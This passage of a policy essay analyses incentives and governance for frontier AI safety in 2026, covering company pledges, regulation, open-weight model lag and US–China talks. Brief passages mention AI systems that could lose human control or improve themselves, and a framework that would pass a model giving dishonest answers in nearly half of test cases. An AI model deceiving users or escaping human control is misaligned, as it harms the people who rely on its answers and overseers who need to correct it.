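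The Pentagon, a very large customer, has punished restraint. Anthropic refused its demand for unrestricted use of the company's model, because of concerns about autonomous weapons and surveillance of Americans, and lost the contract. The institute also reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military uses between 2024 and 2026. This shows that companies drop restrictions when an important customer dislikes them, but it is not simply a decline in safety, because people disagree about whether military work is unsafe.

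The same buying power could support safety. FAR.AI suggests that governments make FAR.AI's minimum standard a condition of their contracts. A government buys on behalf of the outsiders an accident would hurt, so it has a better reason than a bank to pay for their protection.

Investors have been willing to fund careful and careless companies alike. Anthropic completed the largest initial public offering on record in November 2026, after warning buyers about catastrophic risks and telling them that it might slow down with the rest of the industry. Its reputation for caution did not deter investors, but this does not mean they paid extra for it, since they were also buying a share of very fast growth. They have also had little time to react to a real sacrifice, because the company announced its training delay only 11 days after its shares began trading.

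Recruits may be the most promising group, because researchers are scarce, understand the risks better than most customers do, and can take their skills to a rival. Amodei claims that rivals take an interest in whatever attracts recruits to Anthropic. This would be fairly easy to test by asking people who turned down job offers why, and checking whether the companies they rejected then changed anything. He adds that customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect, but gives no figures.

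In the example's terms, *m* is probably above zero but well below the cost of being careful alone. Insurers add little to it, and a large customer can make it negative.

### Anthropic's "race to the top"

These facts can also test Amodei's claim that Anthropic's example starts a race to the top. If competition for talent, customers and public approval pushes other companies to match its practices, safety across the industry should improve over time, and companies should keep the costly practices as well as the cheap ones.

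Some practices did spread. Meta's grade rose, and the institute credits the company with a more detailed safety framework and with paying outsiders who find flaws linked to catastrophic risks. Several other companies published fuller frameworks in 2026. But American and European legal deadlines were approaching, so these laws may have contributed as much as Anthropic's example.

The overall trend is less encouraging. Of the eight companies the institute graded in both winter 2025 and summer 2026, one improved, three stayed level and four fell. The reviewers graded against fixed standards, so the four did not fall simply because others did better. However, the institute had added indicators on safety incidents and military work, which may have lowered some grades.

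Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or dropped their promises to pause unilaterally. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) interpreted the report as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a durable replacement. These were the companies' most demanding promises, and Anthropic, which was supposed to set the example, withdrew its own.

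Amodei concedes that the strategy works best for the company in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. He says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead to follow its mission. Mowshowitz agrees that it sometimes does this, but not always. He also considers the "top" of this race woefully inadequate. If he is right, reaching it sooner would not be worth much.

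The race to the top therefore seems real but weak. It can spread practices that take little effort and are easy for others to see, such as publishing a framework. It has not made companies keep promises when doing so would mean losing their place in the market. In the same essay, Amodei asks Congress for compulsory testing and limits on pace, so he does not claim that the race is enough on its own.

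Anthropic's recent six-week training delay will be a better test than any earlier case of whether rivals will copy an expensive safety measure. The company also moved more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to safety projects, according to Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, and it wants other developers to follow. If they slow down too, its example will have worked. If they use the six weeks to overtake Anthropic, its shareholders will bear the cost of being careful alone.

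### The combination the evidence best supports

Since the rewards for safety are small, the law has to supply most of the incentive. The best-supported combination would work like this:

- **A legal minimum.** Any developer whose models reach the frontier must pass outside tests before release and meet basic standards of security during training. Smaller models stay exempt.
- **Examiners inside the companies.** A regulator licenses them, assigns them to developers and pays them from a common fee. They also receive incident reports, and hiding an incident costs far more than reporting it.
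- **Penalties that exceed the gain.** The regulator can suspend a model, since a developer will feel the loss of sales much more than a fine of $1 million.
- **Liability for harm to outsiders.** Each developer's own insurance pays first, and a compulsory pool covers claims beyond that.
- **Ratings and shared research above the minimum.** Ratings show customers and recruits who does more than the law requires, and research makes it cheaper for everyone to do so.

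These parts reinforce one another. Suppose research lowers the cost of safety in the example from 3 to 2, and ratings lead customers to move 0.5 of the market away from a firm that cuts safety. The firm now gains only 1.5 by cutting it. A penalty of 6 then deters cheating if examiners catch more than a quarter of cheats, whereas the original example needed a penalty of 12 at that detection rate. Liability would reduce the gain further.

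Nuclear inspection and drug trials provide evidence for the compulsory parts, because both combined close examination with an authority that could stop a company from operating or selling. The evidence for a pool comes from a single industry, and the case for ratings depends on customers who have not yet shown much interest. Agreed limits on pace should wait for a law. Of the bills before Congress in December 2026, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to this combination, since it includes embedded government evaluators, liability and a power to limit pace.

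The weakest part is the legal minimum. A medicines regulator can check whether patients in a trial got better, but nobody has an equally good test for whether a very capable AI system will stay under human control. The *AI Safety Index* gave no company better than a D+ for its preparations against losing that control. It also questioned whether studying a model's internal workings or written reasoning would be enough, because "detection is not prevention". An examiner can confirm that a developer ran every required test, but not that a model which passes them is safe. With the knowledge available in 2026, all the leading developers could honestly meet a legal minimum that still failed to prevent the worst accidents.

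## Could outsiders or new technology overturn the rules?

An agreement among the leading American developers would cover only part of the danger, because other developers, many of them Chinese, publish open-weight models that trail the best by about four to seven months. That lead gives the American developers enough time to test each model before release, but not to delay training repeatedly. Faster AI research could undermine an agreement even without new competitors, since tests would go out of date sooner and each week of testing would set a developer back further.

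### Invasion, crisis and state action

Fligstein expects invading firms, economic crises or governments to upset settled markets. Frontier AI is not yet a settled market, so these forces are more likely to prevent a stable order from forming than to overturn one.

Invaders usually come from nearby markets, but they can also be firms selling the same product elsewhere in the world, such as Chinese developers. Fligstein adds that invaders may ally with firms already in the market. China is looking for allies among countries, especially those without a frontier developer. *Tech leaders to UN* (ABC News, 2026) reports that at the UN Security Council in September 2026, China's ambassador, Fu Cong, urged countries to promote open-source models and warned of powers seeking "digital hegemony". *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) also reports that Beijing is courting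 the rest of the world with open-source AI.

Outsiders may displace the leading firms without changing how firms compete. A Chinese company that overtook OpenAI and sold access to its models in the same way could, in principle, join the same safety agreement. A company that gives its model weights away would be harder to include.

An economic crisis would put pressure on the members themselves. If demand fell, OpenAI and Anthropic would still owe money for computing power, so they could least afford a delay while their customers were switching to cheaper open models. But a slump might also slow the race by cutting the money available for training.

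State action has so far mostly protected leading American AI companies from Chinese rivals. On 16 November the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, said that Nvidia's second-tier H200 was the best chip China could buy under licence, and that China's own chips were probably many years behind.

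### How far behind are the outsiders?

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking the best open-weight model's score and finding how long ago a closed model, which customers can use only through its developer, first reached it. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, open models were three months behind in October 2025 and four months behind on average between January and May 2026. Epoch AI compares the 2026 gap in scores to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) calls the change a slight widening, but one month is small enough that open models may be keeping pace.

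Tests of particular skills give longer lags. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reports measurements of cyber capabilities by Britain's AI Security Institute, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists newer results for cyber and visual reasoning. The table also includes an estimate from yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), based on Artificial Analysis's index of general capability.

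| What the test measured | Date | Lag of the best open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
| General capability (Epoch AI) | October 2025 | 3 months |
| General capability (Epoch AI) | January to May 2026 | 4 months |
| General capability (Artificial Analysis scores) | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber capabilities (AI Security Institute) | August 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Visual and spatial reasoning (Epoch AI) | September 2026 | about 7 months |
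| Cyber capabilities (Epoch AI) | October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

These figures probably make the outsiders look closer than they are. *How far behind are open models?* compares 17 benchmarks and finds that open models lag by four to six months where the questions are public, but by eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can train towards public questions, deliberately or because the answers leak into their data. They also choose which results to publish. The Chinese start-up Moonshot AI reported results on 35 benchmarks when it announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 in July. The model beat Claude Fable 5 on 12 of them, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026).

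A lag in months is also a poor measure of how far ahead the leader is now. In June, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching a GPT model that was 3.4 months older, but Claude Fable 5 had already scored 60.

### Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers

Meta and xAI are outside the group planning SAFA, but they accept some oversight. The White House accord covers both companies, so they are due to hire outside auditors by the end of December.

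In its first safety framework, from February 2025, Meta promised to stop developing a model that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. Under that wording, a capability that a rival's model already offered might not count. Meta published the weights of its Llama models for years, but Mark Zuckerberg wrote in July 2025 that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced. He later opposed the executive order that would have created an officially supervised standards body.

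Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause, and founded xAI the same year. The company's framework of August 2025 contains numerical limits, which makes it easier to check than most. But some limits are very loose. Under one, a model could give dishonest answers in just under half the cases on a standard test and still pass. In the same month, xAI also published the weights of an older model, Grok 2.5.

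In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, also signed safety commitments drawn up by a Chinese industry alliance. They agreed to test their models for misuse and be more open about them, but did not name a level of danger at which they would stop. Chinese law also requires public chatbots to pass a security review, which focuses heavily on political content. A Chinese developer may therefore face stricter control than an American one and still do less testing for biological weapons. In the Future of Life Institute's summer index, no Chinese company scored above D− overall.

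### Why rules at release miss open-weight models

Once people have downloaded a model, its developer cannot filter or withdraw their copies, and Semafor points out that users can remove the guardrails. Someone who retrains a copy has in effect made a new model that no company released and nobody tested.

A rule could still stop the developer from publishing the weights. But SAFA would have no authority over a company in Beijing, and a government order to suspend a model would come too late once copies were circulating.

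Some safeguards can survive a model's publication. Researchers at the non-profit EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute showed in 2025 that removing texts about dangerous biology before training left a model without that knowledge even after extensive retraining. But a user could supply the missing information in a prompt.

The size of the best open models also gives governments some control. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which at one byte each would fill the memory of about twenty H200 chips. Few individuals could run it at home, so most people would use it through a hosting company, which a government could regulate. Such regulation would not stop a foreign state or a well-funded criminal group.

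An agreement among closed developers would therefore do more to delay the spread of a dangerous capability than to prevent it. If the leading closed models learn to find a new kind of software flaw, open models may be able to do the same about half a year later. Software companies could fix many flaws in that time, but half a year would help much less against biological weapons, because new vaccines and treatments usually take longer to develop.

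### How much safety can a lead pay for?

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader can be more careful when it is further ahead. The figures for 2026 suggest roughly how long the leading American developers could delay without losing their lead.

Suppose the leaders are four months, or about 17 weeks, ahead, and the outsiders keep to their own pace whatever the leaders do. A 30-day review before release, the longest the government currently requests, would cut that lead to about 13 weeks. Later reviews would not shorten it further, because if every model comes out four weeks after it is ready, new models still arrive at the usual intervals.

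A pause in training costs more because it also pushes back every later model. If each generation of models needed a six-week delay, like the one Anthropic announced in November, the lead would shrink by six weeks every time. After *n* generations, the remaining lead would be

*L* − *d* − *nk*,

where *L* is the original lead, *d* is the length of the review and *k* is the training delay for each generation. With *L* = 17, *d* = 4 and *k* = 6, the leaders would be one week ahead after two generations and five weeks behind after three. The lag in cyber capabilities is longer, at about 28 weeks, and would last for four generations.

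American developers allege that Chinese companies train on their models' outputs. If so, the leaders might do better than this, because those companies would also have to wait for any model the leaders delayed.

But a lead over Chinese companies is little help to an American developer whose closest rival is also American. Anthropic cannot use all of a 17-week lead over Zhipu to slow down if OpenAI is only three weeks behind. The leading American companies would have to slow down together, including Meta and xAI if they were close enough to benefit from the others' delay.

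They would also need the government to accept a smaller lead. Sedensky (2026) reports in *Bessent* that Trump has resisted calls for a slowdown because he thinks it would help China catch up. Bessent called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that hackers use in cyberattacks. Repeated training delays do not fit this policy, but pre-release testing fits it fairly well because it would use only about a quarter of the four-month lead.

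### When AI speeds up AI research

Developers increasingly use their own models to write code and run experiments. Reuters' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* (2026) reports warnings that AI systems could soon improve themselves and that humans could lose control of them. Faster research could cause problems for a standards body long before that happens.

Suppose AI doubles the pace of progress. If a standards body needs a year to write a test and check that it works, models will have advanced as much before anyone uses the test as they used to in two years. A 30-day review will also set a developer back as much as a 60-day review did before, so developers will be more tempted to skip reviews or cut them short.

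The ranking of the companies could change too. If outsiders stayed four months behind the leaders, the gap in capability would eventually double. If they lacked the chips to speed up at all, the gap would keep growing. The same could happen between two American companies if one automated its research a few months before the other. SAFA's founders are now roughly equal, which gives each a reason to cooperate, but a company that expected to be far ahead within months would have less reason to accept common rules. Faster research could also help a small outsider if it found a way to train a strong model with much less computing power.

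Rules that apply at release would miss the most important period, because a developer can use a new model for research before anyone outside the company has seen it. Anthropic's voluntary plan to wait 14 days before using a new model this way is one of the few existing rules aimed at this problem.

Such rules may also need frequent revision. Anthropic changed its own threshold for automated research twice in 2026, but a standards body would need several rivals to agree on each change. Stan reports that OpenAI has asked the US government to lead work on global standards for systems that improve themselves. This suggests that OpenAI does not expect an industry body to be enough.

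A more reassuring view is that the need for computing power and capital will keep the field small. An AI system that thinks of a hundred experiments still needs chips to run them, and few companies can afford enough. Chips would stay scarce even as ideas became plentiful, so the same few companies would stay ahead and have time to agree on rules. American export controls on chips strengthen this argument.

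Access to advanced chips does more to explain which developers lead than which ones follow. Chinese developers have stayed within months of the leaders, although Bessent thinks China's chips are years behind. The safety rules have to cover followers too, because a model that can help someone build a weapon is just as dangerous after better models appear.

### Can rules cross borders?

Fligstein calls a market globalised when a few firms that know one another operate across countries with a common conception of control. American frontier developers could perhaps come to share such a conception among themselves. For it to include Chinese developers, the American and Chinese governments would at least have to tolerate it, and both regard AI as a contest between their countries.

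On 22 September 2026, 21 countries and the European Union called for international oversight of frontier AI, according to Stan. On the same day, Trump told the UN that the United States "rejects" global regulation of AI. Without American support, these countries could still set conditions for selling models in their own markets, as the EU already does, but they could not inspect a training run in California or Shanghai.

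Sam Altman addressed the Security Council the next day. He promised that OpenAI would slow down, and asked for "accurate and speedy" incident reports and secure channels for companies and governments to share them. He denied that OpenAI was in a race that prevented it from being careful, and said it had slowed down on its own before. That is hard to reconcile with its hurried release of GPT-5.2 in December 2025. ABC News' *OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs at UN call for global cooperation on AI* (2026) also notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both released new models in the week since their leaders first called for pacing.

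Dario Amodei asked the Council for common testing standards and for an agreement not to let AI build biological weapons, with a way to verify which models could do so. Biological weapons are probably the most promising subject for a global rule, since hardly any government gains from letting strangers make them. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, answered that fears about control were no reason to constrain AI with a "new global governance structure". Britain plans to seek a single set of safety standards when it leads the G20 in 2027.

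Not all other countries put safety first. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that in consultations before a 2026 UN meeting, governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with developing and using AI) as the top priority, while most other groups chose safety. China's free models offer these governments what they want, so the governments may resist any rule that restricts open weights. Broad principles are easier to agree on. The Brussels Times' *Dozens of countries, including Belgium, sign 'safe, trustworthy and robust' AI statement* reports that 86 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration at the New Delhi summit, but it contains no binding commitments.

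The United States and China have also made two narrow agreements. In September they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, although some experts thought such steps could keep problems from escalating. Bessent later said that the dialogue would also cover how to assess advanced models before deployment, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). Those talks could eventually lead to comparable tests in both countries. By mid-November, however, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert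 Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

The second agreement came at a meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November. By Bessent's account, Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. Neither side has explained how this will work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). At the same gathering, Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026), while Trump promised to block "globalist regulation" of AI (CBS News, *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting*, 2026).

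Neither agreement restricts commercial competition. Bessent said the military pledge had "nothing to do with competition", and an incident channel does not require either country to delay a model. The channel could still help an industry agreement, because American developers would have less reason to fear being surprised by a Chinese accident.

The hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963 was similarly limited. It carried messages in a crisis but did not restrict any weapons. The first treaties limiting nuclear missiles followed in 1972, when each side could count the other's launchers by satellite. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not which model is training inside or which safety tests the developer has run.
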